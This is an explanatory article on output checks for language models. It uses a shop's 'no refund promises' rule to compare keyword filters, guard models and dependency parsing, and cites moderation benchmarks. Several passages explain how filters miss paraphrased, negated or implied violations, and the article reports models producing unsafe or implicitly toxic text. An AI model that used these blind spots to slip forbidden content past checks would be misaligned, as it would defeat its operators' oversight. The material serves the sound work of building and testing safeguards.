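# Detecting Implied Prohibited Actions in Language Model Outputs

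## What output checks look for, and what it means for a text to imply an action

An output check is a program that examines what a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has written and then passes, flags or blocks it. Whoever runs the model usually has a policy, a set of written rules about what the model must not do, promise, recommend or help with, and the output check applies that policy to each answer. The simplest checks look for listed words. They can miss an answer that conveys a forbidden action without naming it, and they can flag or block an answer that names the action but does nothing wrong.

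### Between the model and the user

Most output checks run after the model has finished its answer and before the user sees any of it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful content from a model's internal states, writes the resulting delay as a sum:

$$L = T_{\text{pf}} + T_{\text{llm}} + T_{\text{rf}} + 2T_{\text{net}}$$

Here $T_{\text{pf}}$ is the time a filter spends on the user's message, $T_{\text{llm}}$ the time the model takes to answer, $T_{\text{rf}}$ the time the output check takes, and $T_{\text{net}}$ the network time. The terms add up because the steps cannot overlap. The check cannot start until the model finishes its answer, and the user gets nothing until the check is done. For guard models, which are language models trained or prompted to judge whether text breaks a policy, the paper cites delays from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn.

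GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from the British government's published guidance, is a working example. It opened quietly to all users of the GOV.UK phone app in March 2026 and launched officially on 14 May. In the weeks between, more than 7,800 people asked it more than 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

The service first uses pattern matching to screen each question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects any question that contains one. A language model then judges whether the user is attempting a jailbreak, meaning a trick to make the system misbehave. If the question passes both checks, a model composes an answer from relevant GOV.UK pages, and the output check then runs on that answer.

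That check is another call to a language model, which receives the finished answer and a numbered list of rules. According to the developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the model returns `False | None` if the answer is fine and `True | "3, 4"` if it breaks rules 3 and 4. The software then turns the numbers into readable names. The rules cover topics including personal information, advice on anything illegal, and political rhetoric. The official public record of the service, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, adds that the user receives an answer only after it has passed the check.

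*Output guardrails* (2024), the team's design record, explains that the team added an output check after red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. The testing had exposed problems that the developers did not believe better instructions to the model would fix. They considered making a separate model call for each rule, which would be easy to inspect but slow and expensive, and training a model specially for the job, which could be accurate but needed a large set of examples. They instead built a single call with all the rules in one prompt. It was cheaper and faster and did well in their tests, though they noted that a prompt this complex might fail.

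An output check that needs the complete answer makes users wait, because it cannot stop a sentence they have already read. GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to reply in testing, and users liked the idea of seeing the beginning of an answer while the model was still writing the rest. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that this would mean redesigning some of the guardrails. Some guard models judge text as it appears, but they also slow the response. *AERIC* (2026), a paper on monitoring models while they write, found that one such guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, lengthened the average response time by 79% on a set of 63 harmful prompts. The paper's own monitor, which reads internal states that the model computes anyway, lengthened it by 2%.

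### The refund rule

Suppose a shop runs an assistant that answers messages about orders, and its policy contains the rule "the assistant must not promise a refund". Staff decide on refunds, and the shop does not want a chatbot to commit it to one. Here are four outputs:

- (A) "I promise you a refund of $40"
- (B) "The $40 will be back on your card by Friday"
- (C) "I cannot promise you a refund"
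- (D) "Your colleague wrote, 'We promise a refund'"

A breaks the rule explicitly. B also breaks it, because a customer who has asked for their money back and gets this reply will think the shop is refunding them and expect to have $40 by Friday. C keeps the rule and is roughly what the shop would like its assistant to write. D also keeps the rule. It might be written for a member of staff who has asked the assistant to summarise an email thread, in which case the assistant is reporting somebody else's promise, not making one.

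The words "promise" and "refund" both occur in A, C and D, but neither occurs in B. A check that looked for the two words together would get A right and the other three wrong.

A reader of B has to infer that money returning to a card is a refund, and that a flat assurance about the future from the shop's own assistant is a promise. A customer would hardly notice making these inferences, but both go beyond what the words in B strictly mean, and philosophers of language have some precise ways of explaining why.

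### Entailment, implicature and presupposition

One text entails another when the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes the truth of the premises as "necessarily sufficient" for the truth of the conclusion. It contrasts this with inductive arguments, in which true premises make the conclusion very likely but do not guarantee it. A entails that the assistant promises a refund, because the assistant cannot make the promise in A without promising one.

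B is closer to the inductive kind. When money comes back to a customer's card after a complaint, the shop has usually refunded it. But when someone pays by card, the bank may at first only set the money aside for the shop to collect later. If the shop never collects it, the bank releases the money and the customer's balance goes back up without a refund.

Anything B conveys beyond its strict meaning is an implicature. The philosopher H. P. Grice introduced the term for cases in which a speaker means one thing by saying another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* begins with an exchange in which Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and Barb replies that she has to work. Barb has not said that she is staying away, and her sentence does not mean that, but Alan infers it from his question, the assumption that Barb is answering it, and the knowledge that going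 to a party is not work. On Grice's account, hearers presume that speakers are cooperating, and so are being truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as needed. They then work out what a speaker must believe for the remark to fit that presumption. A customer who asks "Can I have my money back?" and reads B makes the same kind of inference.

Grice also proposed a test, which Walczak (2016) describes in *On explicatures, cancellability and cancellation*. An implicature is explicitly cancellable if the speaker can add "but not p" or "I do not mean to imply that p" without contradiction. In Walczak's example, a driver who has run out of petrol is told that there is a garage round the corner. The speaker implies that the garage is open and has petrol to sell, but can add "But it's closed" and still make sense.

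The assistant could add a denial to B without contradicting itself, though it may surprise the customer: "The $40 will be back on your card by Friday. The charge never settled, so no refund is involved." Adding a denial to A gives "I promise you a refund of $40, but I am not promising you a refund", which is a contradiction. So B conveys a refund but does not entail one. An entailment model, which labels pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, might therefore label B and "the assistant promises a refund" as neutral.

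An implicature can also disappear when the context changes, which Grice called contextual cancellation. If the driver only wants to know where the nearest garage is, the remark about the corner doesn't suggest that the driver can get petrol there. Likewise, if the customer has asked "Why does my bank show a pending charge for the order I abandoned?", B's answer explains what will happen to the charge and doesn't suggest a refund. B's words are the same whichever question the customer asked, so a check that receives the answer without the question cannot tell whether they imply a refund.

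Walczak points out that Grice did not think the test decisive. One of Grice's counterexamples is the verb "see". People who know that Macbeth was hallucinating can say that he saw Banquo, although Banquo was not there, and it does not follow that "see" merely implicates that there was something to see. For B, both forms of cancellation give the same result, and the sentence could be true without a refund for an ordinary banking reason, so the verdict looks fairly safe.

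B can still break the rule even though the assistant could have cancelled the suggestion. Walczak argues that cancellation is a thought experiment for the analyst, which nobody in the conversation has to perform. The output the customer reads has no second sentence about an unsettled charge. The objection that the rule forbids promising, and that B only makes a prediction, has some merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar line in Barb's case. If she knew that she did not have to work, she was lying, but if she did have to work and was going to the party anyway, she might be guilty only of misleading Alan. A shop that cared only about explicit promises could write its rule that way. But most shops would write such a rule to stop customers from counting on money that staff have not agreed to pay, and a customer counts on it after B just as much as after A.

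A program probably couldn't list the implicatures of a text just by applying Grice's reasoning. From "Some athletes smoke" people infer that not all athletes do, supposedly because a speaker who knew that all of them did would have said so. The same reasoning would show that the speaker means to deny that *several* athletes smoke, which hardly anyone infers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many such cases, and critics of Grice conclude that the derivation seems to work only to someone who already knows what the sentence implicates. The standard for an output check therefore has to come from how people actually read such sentences, because a check that follows every inference Grice's principles permit will find promises that no customer would see in the text.

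Presupposition is a third way of conveying something, and it matters here because it can survive negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) explains that a speaker presupposes whatever the wording marks as taken for granted. "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them. Many expressions trigger presuppositions, including "stop", "know" and definite descriptions such as "the Prime Minister". The usual test is to negate the sentence, or turn it into a question or an if-clause, and see what remains. "China has not stopped stockpiling metals" still presupposes the earlier stockpiling.

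B presupposes that a particular $40 left the card, but it does not presuppose a refund. "Your refund will arrive by Friday" and "Your refund will not take longer than five days" both do. The "not" in the second sentence applies only to the waiting time, whereas the "not" in C removes the promise. A check that treated every negation as a refusal would therefore miss the refund implied by the second sentence.

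The encyclopedia's summary of how the three relations typically behave looks like this when applied to refunds:

| Relation | Example | Survives negation? | Can the speaker cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A: "I promise you a refund of $40" | No | No |
| Presupposition | "Your refund will arrive by Friday" | Yes | Only when the sentence is negated, questioned or otherwise embedded |
| Implicature | B: "The $40 will be back on your card by Friday" | No | Yes |

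### Overtly, covertly and indirectly unsafe text

AI safety researchers have drawn a related distinction. *Mitigating Covertly Unsafe Text within Natural Language Systems* (Mei, Kabir and colleagues, 2022) proposes a scale for text that can lead to physical injury, based on the number of "degrees of separation" between the words and the harm.

Overtly unsafe text, such as "punch his face", has zero degrees of separation. Following it would cause harm, and its wording is openly violent. Covertly unsafe text has one degree. Following it would also cause harm, but the reader needs one more piece of knowledge to see this. "Pour water on a grease fire" contains no violent word, and it sounds like sensible advice to someone who doesn't know what water does to burning fat. Indirectly unsafe text has two or more degrees and needs a longer chain of inference. "She has no life" doesn't tell anyone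 to do anything, but it might contribute to harm if the person it describes is already in distress.

Mei and colleagues trace covertly unsafe advice to gaps or errors in a system's knowledge. The system may lack a fact, such as the user's nut allergy when it recommends almond milk. It may combine two suggestions that are safe separately but dangerous together. It may also have a fact wrong, as when it recommends holding down a person who is having a seizure. They also observed that no list of keywords or known patterns would find such text automatically. Some of the same researchers built a companion dataset, *SafeText* (Levy, Allaway and colleagues, 2022), which they described as the first benchmark of its kind. It pairs everyday situations with safe and unsafe advice. The language models of the time sometimes produced the unsafe advice and had difficulty rejecting it.

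The scale applies fairly well to the refund rule. A is overt. B is covert, because the reader can get from it to the forbidden promise in one easy inference. An indirect case might be "Customers in your position are usually happy with how things turn out". The reader would need several inferences to get from that to a refund, and reasonable people would disagree about whether the assistant had promised anything.

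The fit is not perfect, because the missing step is of a different sort. Water makes a grease fire worse whatever the speaker meant, so the reader of that sentence needs to know about fires. The reader of B has to judge what the speaker is getting across, as well as know about refunds. Mei and colleagues set such judgements aside by assuming that a reader takes each statement literally and that it spells out all the relevant details. They therefore class "consume potatoes to cure cancer" as safe, since eating potatoes is safe, and class it as unsafe only when the writer adds that no other treatment is necessary. Many readers would draw that conclusion from the shorter version. An output check for implied actions has to infer both what would happen if someone did as the text suggests and what a reader will understand the writer to mean.

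### Counting the errors

A check can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless output that it flags, and a false negative is a violation that it lets pass. The word-matching check for "promise" and "refund" produces two false positives, C and D, and one false negative, B. To compare checks properly one needs many more outputs than four. Suppose that people have read 200 of them and found 40 violations, and that a check then gives these results (the numbers are invented):

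| | Check flags it | Check passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless | 8 | 152 | 160 |
| Total | 38 | 162 | 200 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the check flags, here 8 out of 160, or 5%. The false-negative rate is the share of violations that it misses, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. Recall is the share of violations that it catches, which is one minus the false-negative rate, or 75% here. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are violations, here 30 out of 38, or about 79%. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are violations. The base rate in this table is 20%, far higher than it would be in most services.

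Whether false positives or false negatives matter more depends on the service. In its 2024 design record, the GOV.UK Chat team focused on false positives because each one withholds a good answer from a user. The team accepted that the check might miss some inappropriate answers because the pilot was closed to the public, a reason that does not apply to an app anyone can download.

Many checks produce a score instead of a yes or no, and whoever runs the check picks the threshold above which an output is flagged. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless text. To compare checks without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a check scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. A perfect check has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

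On that measure, small guard models still have difficulty detecting implied harm. *AERIC* tested several on DiaSafety, a set of 1,094 dialogue examples in which safety often depends more on context than on explicit wording. WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.69, Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B scored 0.68, and ShieldGemma-9B scored 0.49, no better than chance. The paper's own monitor scored 0.71 or 0.72, depending on the model whose internal states it read. On a second set, about harmful advice, Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B rose to 0.82, while ShieldGemma-9B fell to 0.37 because it tended to score the harmless advice as more dangerous. All of these guards are much smaller than the best current models, so the figures are a poor guide to how well a larger model could judge a text against a written policy.

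## How keyword, pattern and entity filters work, and what they miss

A keyword filter checks outputs for listed words, patterns or named entities. It takes far less compute to run than a guard model, and is the obvious first check to build for a rule like "the assistant must not promise a refund". Running the four refund outputs through such a filter shows where its errors come from.

### From text to decision

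The filter first normalises the text, removing differences of form that are irrelevant to the rule. It converts everything to lower case, removes stray spaces, and often reverses common substitutions such as "r3fund" for "refund". Without this step, one odd character could hide a listed word. The filter then splits the text into words. Many filters also reduce each word to a stem, so that "promised" and "promises" both count as "promise".

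The filter then looks for matches, most simply by comparing each word with a list. A regular expression can match more than fixed words because it describes a pattern of characters. For example, `promis\w*.*refund` matches any text in which a word beginning with "promis" comes somewhere before "refund", and `\$\d+` matches a dollar sign followed by digits. An entity tagger labels things too numerous to list in full, such as people, companies, dates and sums of money. In B, it would label "$40" as an amount and "Friday" as a date.

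Finally, the filter turns the matches into a decision, often by adding up points and comparing the total with a threshold. Suppose that the promise-and-refund pattern earns 3 points, that an amount or a date earns 1 point each, and that the filter flags any output with 3 points or more:

| Output | Pattern | Entities | Points | Filter's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "I promise you a refund of $40" | Yes | Amount | 4 | Flag | Flag |
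| B: "The $40 will be back on your card by Friday" | No | Amount, date | 2 | Pass | Flag |
| C: "I cannot promise you a refund" | Yes | None | 3 | Flag | Pass |
| D: "Your colleague wrote, 'We promise a refund'" | Yes | None | 3 | Flag | Pass |

A threshold of 2 would catch B. It would also flag "Your $40 order will arrive by Friday", which scores 2 points but doesn't promise a refund.

Commercial filters let the customer choose the threshold. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes a filter that splits a model's answer into sentences, scores each one from 0 to 1 for hate, abuse and profanity, and replaces flagged text with a notice. A trained classifier produces the scores, but the threshold works as it does for a word list.

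### Five causes of error

Some errors occur because a word has more than one meaning. "This phone case shows promise, but read our refund policy before you buy" matches the pattern, although "promise" here means potential. The speaker's identity can matter too. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audited how moderation models treat three slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. The guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed example of all three. Other models often recognised the reclaimed use but still tended to treat it as hateful.

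C contains the same two listed words as A, in the same order, but C is negated. A filter that checks only those words treats both sentences the same way, so it gets one of them wrong. The usual fix is to cancel the match if "not" or "cannot" comes earlier in the sentence. That clears C, but it also wrongly clears "I do not usually do this, but I promise you a refund".

Quotation causes the error in D. Skipping everything inside quotation marks would not fully solve this, because people often report speech without them, as in "Your colleague promised the customer a refund". An assistant can also put its own commitment inside quotation marks, as in "Our answer is 'yes, we promise a refund'".

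Keyword filters miss paraphrases. "I guarantee you'll get your money back" breaks the rule without using either listed word. Adding synonyms from a good thesaurus would be enough to catch this example, since "guarantee" is close to "promise" and "get your money back" is close to "get a refund".

Adding synonyms to a filter's word list would not catch B, because "back on your card" is not a synonym for "refund". A customer infers the refund from knowing how shops and card payments work, and a word list contains none of that knowledge.

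### Why a longer list raises false alarms

The natural response to a miss is to add the missing phrase to the list. If a filter flags any output that contains a listed term, adding a term can only increase the outputs flagged or leave them unchanged. Misses can therefore only fall or stay the same, and false alarms can only rise or stay the same.

Here is how that might look for 200 outputs, of which 40 are violations and 160 are harmless (the numbers are invented):

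| Terms on the list | Violations caught | Harmless outputs flagged | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "promise" followed by "refund" | 12 | 10 | 70% | 6% |
| The same, plus "refund" alone | 24 | 60 | 40% | 38% |
| The same, plus "back on your card" | 31 | 72 | 23% | 45% |
| The same, plus "card" | 38 | 130 | 5% | 81% |

Some terms raise more false alarms than others for each violation they catch. Adding "back on your card" catches 7 more violations and raises 12 more false alarms, while adding "card" catches another 7 but raises 58 more. Choosing terms well can therefore improve the list, until the remaining violations contain only words that are common in harmless answers.

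Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, describe a safety system for educational chatbots that ranks terms in this way. It screens students' questions against about 20,000 keywords. Because matching the full list produced too many false positives, they gave each word $w$ a score:

$$S(w) = \frac{\bigl(N_{\text{unsafe}}(w)+\alpha\bigr)\,/\,\bigl(N_{\text{unsafe}}(\neg w)+\alpha\bigr)}{\bigl(N_{\text{safe}}(w)+\alpha\bigr)\,/\,\bigl(N_{\text{safe}}(\neg w)+\alpha\bigr)}$$

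$N_{\text{unsafe}}(w)$ counts the unsafe examples that contain the word, $N_{\text{unsafe}}(\neg w)$ counts those that don't, and the other two terms do the same for safe examples. The constant $\alpha$, usually 1, prevents division by zero. A score above 1 means that the word is more typical of unsafe text. In the invented refund sample, the promise-and-refund pattern scores $(13/29)/(11/151)$, or about 6.2, and "refund" alone scores about 2.4. If "card" appears in 20 of the violations and 90 of the harmless outputs, it scores about 0.8, so it is slightly more typical of harmless outputs.

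The words with the highest scores go on a list, and the system immediately blocks any question that contains one. It checks for the other words only after a trained classifier has assessed the question in context. The classifier also checks for irony, metaphor and other things that the keywords miss. The system blocks questions that the classifier scores above 0.92 and sends those between 0.04 and 0.92 to the chatbot with instructions for answering safely.

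Some developers knowingly choose the long list. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of whether reading about AI changes how a model behaves, researchers used a keyword and pattern filter to remove text about AI from the training data. The filter favored recall over precision and flagged 9.30% of the documents in the main training set. The researchers thought it was probably unsuitable for production use, but false alarms did little harm in their experiment because they could replace a wrongly discarded document with another. A shop that wrongly blocks an answer to a customer can't substitute a different one.

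### HateCheck

Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck in 2021 to show which causes of error affect a given system. It covers hate speech, but most of the causes also apply to refunds. An ordinary test set gives one overall score, which hides particular weaknesses and can overstate how well a system works if it has learned the quirks of similar data. HateCheck has 29 tests, each for a single ability. The researchers chose them after reviewing earlier work and interviewing people from civil society organisations.

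Eighteen of the functions cover hateful text, including threats, implied insults and five kinds of altered spelling. The other eleven cover harmless text that a system might mistake for hate. The researchers made many of the cases from templates by filling in a blank for the target with seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. The full set has 3,728 cases, of which 2,563 are hateful and 1,165 are not.

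| Cause of error | What HateCheck tests | Refund counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Word sense | Harmless words that look like slurs; reclaimed slurs; swearing that attacks nobody | "This phone case shows promise..." |
| Negation | Hateful statements that the writer negates | C |
| Quotation | Replies that quote hate in order to condemn it | D |
| Paraphrase and world knowledge | Implied insults | B |

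The first systems did badly. *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* (Goldzycher and Schneider, 2022) reports their original accuracy scores alongside the 79.4% its own entailment model achieved. SiftNinja, a commercial moderation product, got 33.2% of the cases right. Two classifiers based on the language model BERT got 60.2% and 63.2%, and Perspective, a moderation service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, got 76.6%.

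The mix of cases makes these scores look better than they are. SiftNinja scored barely above the 31.2% that a program would get by flagging nothing, and both BERT classifiers scored below the 68.8% that a program would get by flagging every sentence.

These are historical scores. Perspective itself closes on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, ran newer systems on HateCheck in April and May 2025. They reported F1, which combines precision and recall:

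$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

OpenAI's moderation service, limited to its hate categories, scored 0.996. It caught all 2,563 hateful cases and wrongly flagged 23 harmless ones. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, scored 0.887 and missed 494 hateful cases. Perspective scored 0.851. It missed 482 hateful cases and wrongly flagged 249 harmless ones, for an accuracy of about 80%.

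By 2025 a trained classifier could handle nearly everything in HateCheck, but the test had been public for four years, and it is less clear how well that ability extends beyond it. Willats and colleagues put three new groups into the templates: Trump voters, furries (fans of human-like animal characters) and homeless people. OpenAI's hate-only score fell to 0.923, Llama Guard 3's to 0.420 and Perspective's to 0.143. Policy may explain part of the fall, since many definitions of hate speech do not protect these groups. But the wording of the attacks had not changed, so the earlier scores must have depended heavily on which group was named.

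Quotation is still difficult for some general-purpose language models. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5 on HateCheck, using a range of definitions of hate speech. Llama-3 was wrong on 94% of replies that quote hate to condemn it, Mistral on 77% and Flan-T5 on 85%. Llama-3 was wrong on 37% of negated hateful statements and Flan-T5 on 22%. If the same weakness applies to refunds, some models that handle C correctly would still flag D.

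### Implied harm in longer text

HateCheck's cases are short and fairly plain. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, tested five classifiers on replies that GPT-3.5-turbo had written, which conveyed something toxic without any openly abusive word. Three people labelled each reply. The classifiers missed between 58% and 97% of the replies that people judged toxic. For comparison, the researchers ran them on offensive tweets that earlier researchers had collected by searching for offensive keywords:

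| Classifier | Share of offensive tweets missed | Share of implicitly toxic replies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 14.1% | 96.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 73.2% | 96.7% |
| RoBERTa, trained on implied hate about minorities | 14.4% | 75.1% |
| RoBERTa, trained on hostile chatbot dialogues | 1.9% | 64.1% |
| Davinci003, a prompted language model | 6.2% | 58.5% |

All five classifiers did worse on the implicit replies, although OpenAI's service had already missed most of the tweets. None of them is a keyword filter, and a filter with a list of abusive words would presumably do even worse, since the replies contain no such words.

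Better training data helped a great deal. Wen and colleagues trained another RoBERTa, a small language model, on hostile dialogues and 4,000 labelled toxic replies. It caught 82% of the replies from GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with 36% for the version trained only on the dialogues. The improvement may not fully carry over to other sources, because the new training examples came from the same sources as the test. Some misses also seem to have come from missing knowledge and reasoning, since Davinci003 caught replies it had previously missed once the researchers added their own written analysis to its prompt.

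Later audits found a similar gap in commercial services. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five services in 2024. Perspective missed 21% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments, a set of mostly explicit comments, and 75% in ToxiGen, a partly synthetic set of implied ones. Amazon's service missed 8% and 52%. Google's missed only 2% in Civil Comments but flagged 58% of the harmless comments there. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on group names. Given 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service labelled 385 as toxic, much as a keyword list containing "Jewish" would.

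Newer models still showed this gap. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tested twelve systems on hostile arguments that sound reasonable. On average, the systems detected 76.8% of ordinary hate speech, but only 43.5%, 32.9% and 21.2% of three increasingly indirect versions. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 91.6% to 49.8% on the most indirect version. The benchmark measures only how much hate speech the systems catch, not how many harmless arguments they would flag. People also found the most indirect texts harder to recognize. In a sample, a majority of annotators judged 64% of them hateful, compared with 85% of the least indirect of the three versions.

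Su and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt stating the missing inference. For the small model Qwen3-4B, detection of the most indirect texts rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. Some of that rise is unsurprising, because the added sentence often states the hostile claim openly. But the rise suggests that the model could recognise the hostility and had failed to infer it. Similarly, if someone appended "The shop is giving the customer a refund" to B, even a filter that looked only for "refund" would flag it.

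### Where filters work well

A filter works well when the forbidden thing has a fixed form, as a payment card number does. GOV.UK Chat uses pattern matching to keep card numbers out of users' questions. A regular expression can find a string of digits of the right length, and a checksum then tests whether it could be a card number. The test doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds all the digits together. For a valid number, the total is a multiple of 10. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30. About one in ten random strings passes, so the checksum removes roughly 90% of accidental matches, such as order numbers. A payment system accepts only the digits themselves, not a paraphrase, and the number is just as sensitive inside quotation marks.

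Filters also take little compute. Standard algorithms can look for thousands of terms in a single pass over the text, while a guard model has to run a neural network. The difference grows if the check runs repeatedly as the answer appears. *AERIC* found that running ShieldGemma-9B this way lengthened the average response time by 159%, and running WildGuard lengthened it by 217%.

Filter decisions are also easy to inspect. A filter can record which term matched and where, so staff who want to know why output C never reached the customer can find the pattern, change it and rerun all four outputs. They would learn much less from a classifier's score of 0.83.

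These strengths make a filter useful as a first stage for selecting texts to send to a slower model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous knowledge from training data, compared two ways of using such a filter. One rejected every document that contained two or more blocked terms, and the other sent those documents to a trained classifier. Outright rejection was better at removing dangerous knowledge, but it lowered average scores on general knowledge tests by slightly less than one percentage point.

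For the refund rule, the first stage could use the longest list in the invented example, since a second model would clear most of the false alarms. B contains "card", so it would go to that model. But so would 168 of the 200 outputs, so the shop would avoid only 16% of the model calls, and the two violations that contain no listed term would still reach customers. A shop whose assistant mostly answers questions about opening hours and sizes would avoid more of the calls.

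## Extracting who does what with dependency parsing

The keyword filter flagged both "I promise you a refund of $40" and "I cannot promise you a refund" because each contains "promise" followed by "refund". The two outputs differ in grammar, which a program can analyze with a dependency parse, a tree of labelled grammatical links between the words of a sentence. The program can use these links to find who does what to what and whether the action is negated.

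### How to read a parse

Each link joins a word to the word it depends on. In "Joe resets the router", an example from *Catch me, Yes we can!* (Kim, Song et al., 2018), both "Joe" and "router" depend on "resets". The usual notation gives the link's label, then the governing word, then the dependent one. `nsubj(resets, Joe)` means that "Joe" is the subject of "resets", and `dobj(resets, router)` means that "router" is its direct object. One word, normally the main verb, depends on no other word and is the root of the tree.

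An output check needs only a few of the labels:

| Label | What it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `nsubj` | Subject of a verb | "Joe resets the router": resets → Joe |
| `dobj` | Direct object | "Joe resets the router": resets → router |
| `nsubjpass` | Subject of a passive verb | "The router was reset": reset → router |
| `neg` | Negation | "Joe did not reset the router": reset → not |
| `ccomp` | A clause that completes a verb | "Joe said he reset the router": said → reset |
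| `xcomp` | The same, but the clause has no subject of its own | "Joe refused to reset the router": refused → reset |
| `conj` | A second item joined by "and" or "but" | "Joe waited and reset the router": waited → reset |

The subject of a passive verb is the thing acted on, so a program that treats the passive label `nsubjpass` like `dobj` gets the same verb and object from "We promised a refund" and "A refund was promised".

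These are the older Stanford labels, and the English models of spaCy, a popular parsing library, still use most of them. A newer scheme, Universal Dependencies, shortens `dobj` to `obj` and has no separate label for negation. If a developer replaces the parser without updating the check, the check may silently stop finding objects.

A parser is usually a model trained on sentences annotated by people, so it can make mistakes. General-purpose language models can also parse. *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing* (2025) prompts them to write a table in which each row gives one word's part of speech, the number of the word it depends on, and the label for the link between them.

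Here are the parses of A, C and D, with each word indented under the one it depends on:

```
A:  promise (root)
        nsubj: I
        iobj: you
        dobj: refund
            det: a
            nmod: $40

C:  promise (root)
        nsubj: I
        aux: can
        neg: not
        iobj: you
        dobj: refund
            det: a

D:  wrote (root)
        nsubj: colleague
            poss: your
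        ccomp: promise
            nsubj: we
            dobj: refund
                det: a
```

The label `iobj` marks the indirect object, here the person receiving the promise. The other labels mark articles, auxiliary verbs, possessives and phrases such as "of $40". All three trees contain `dobj(promise, refund)`. C also has a negation attached to "promise", and in D the whole promise clause is beneath "wrote", whose subject is the colleague.

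### From the parse to a decision

A check for the refund rule could use the parse like this:

1. Parse each sentence.
2. Find the main verb of every clause. Looking only at the root would miss the promise in "I am pleased to say that we promise you a refund".
3. Extract the actor, the verb and the object, treating a passive subject as the object.
4. Reduce each word to its base form, so that "promised refunds" becomes the verb-object pair (promise, refund).
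5. Add synonyms, such as "guarantee" for "promise" and "reimbursement" for "refund".
6. Look up the pair in a list of forbidden pairs.
7. If it is there, look for a negation attached to the verb, or to a verb above it that governs it through `ccomp` or `xcomp`.
8. Work out who is speaking. Clear the match if the actor is not the assistant or the shop, or if the clause reports somebody else's words.

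The four outputs then give these results:

| Output | Actor | Pair | Listed? | Negated? | Whose promise? | Check's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | I | (promise, refund) | Yes | No | The assistant's | Flag | Flag |
| B | The $40 | (be, no object) | No | – | – | Pass | Flag |
| C | I | (promise, refund) | Yes | Yes | – | Pass | Pass |
| D | We | (promise, refund) | Yes | No | The colleague's | Pass | Pass |

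Word matching got only A right. The parse also helps with several sentences that caused trouble for the keyword filter. In "This phone case shows promise, but read our refund policy before you buy", "promise" is the object of "shows", so the pairs are (show, promise) and (read, policy), and neither is on the list. In "I do not usually do this, but I promise you a refund", "not" modifies "do". The verb "promise" is attached to "do" by a `conj` link, which does not carry the negation across, so the check correctly flags the sentence.

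Step 8 can distinguish some reports from endorsements. "As your colleague wrote, we promise you a refund" makes a promise that D only reports. Its root is "promise", and "wrote" depends on it, whereas in D "wrote" is the root and "promise" depends on it. The check still needs a list of reporting verbs and a list of names for the shop, since "Acme promises you a refund" may be the shop's own commitment.

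Step 7 does not handle every negation correctly. "I refuse to promise you a refund" contains no negative word, so the check would wrongly flag it unless its developers also listed verbs such as "refuse" and "decline". "I have not forgotten that we promised you a refund" has a negation above "promised" in the parse, so step 7 would wrongly clear it, even though the sentence presupposes the promise. The rule must treat "not forgotten" and "not said" differently, although their parses have the same shape.

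Matching verb-object pairs also misses some paraphrases, because the forbidden action may be spread over two clauses. In "I guarantee you'll get your money back", the object of "guarantee" is a clause, and the only verb-object pair is (get, money), with the customer as the actor. Adding synonyms of "refund" won't make this pair match (promise, refund). The developers would need a second pattern in which a verb of commitment governs a clause about getting money, and another entry for "I'll refund you $40", where "refund" is the verb.

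B passes for a different reason:

```
B:  be (root)
        nsubj: $40
        aux: will
        advmod: back
        nmod: card
        nmod: Friday
```

Some schemes would make "back" the root, but none would label a promise or a refund, because the sentence has no word for either. The parse is correct. The developers could catch B by adding a pattern for an amount of money that "will be" on a card, but this would also flag "The $40 will be on your gift card by Friday", a harmless reply to a customer who has just paid for a top-up. If the pattern also required "back", the check would no longer flag the gift card reply, but it would still wrongly flag B when the customer has asked about a pending charge that the shop never collected. Avoiding these errors requires knowledge of how refunds and card payments work, which is the kind of knowledge a semantic graph can store.

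### Forbidden commands in phishing emails

Kim and colleagues ran a large test of verb-object matching. Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away passwords, money or other things of value. Most earlier detectors relied on links and header information, which phone calls and chat messages don't have, so they wanted a method that used only the words. They reasoned that an attacker must at some point either ask a question with a private answer or tell the victim to do something forbidden.

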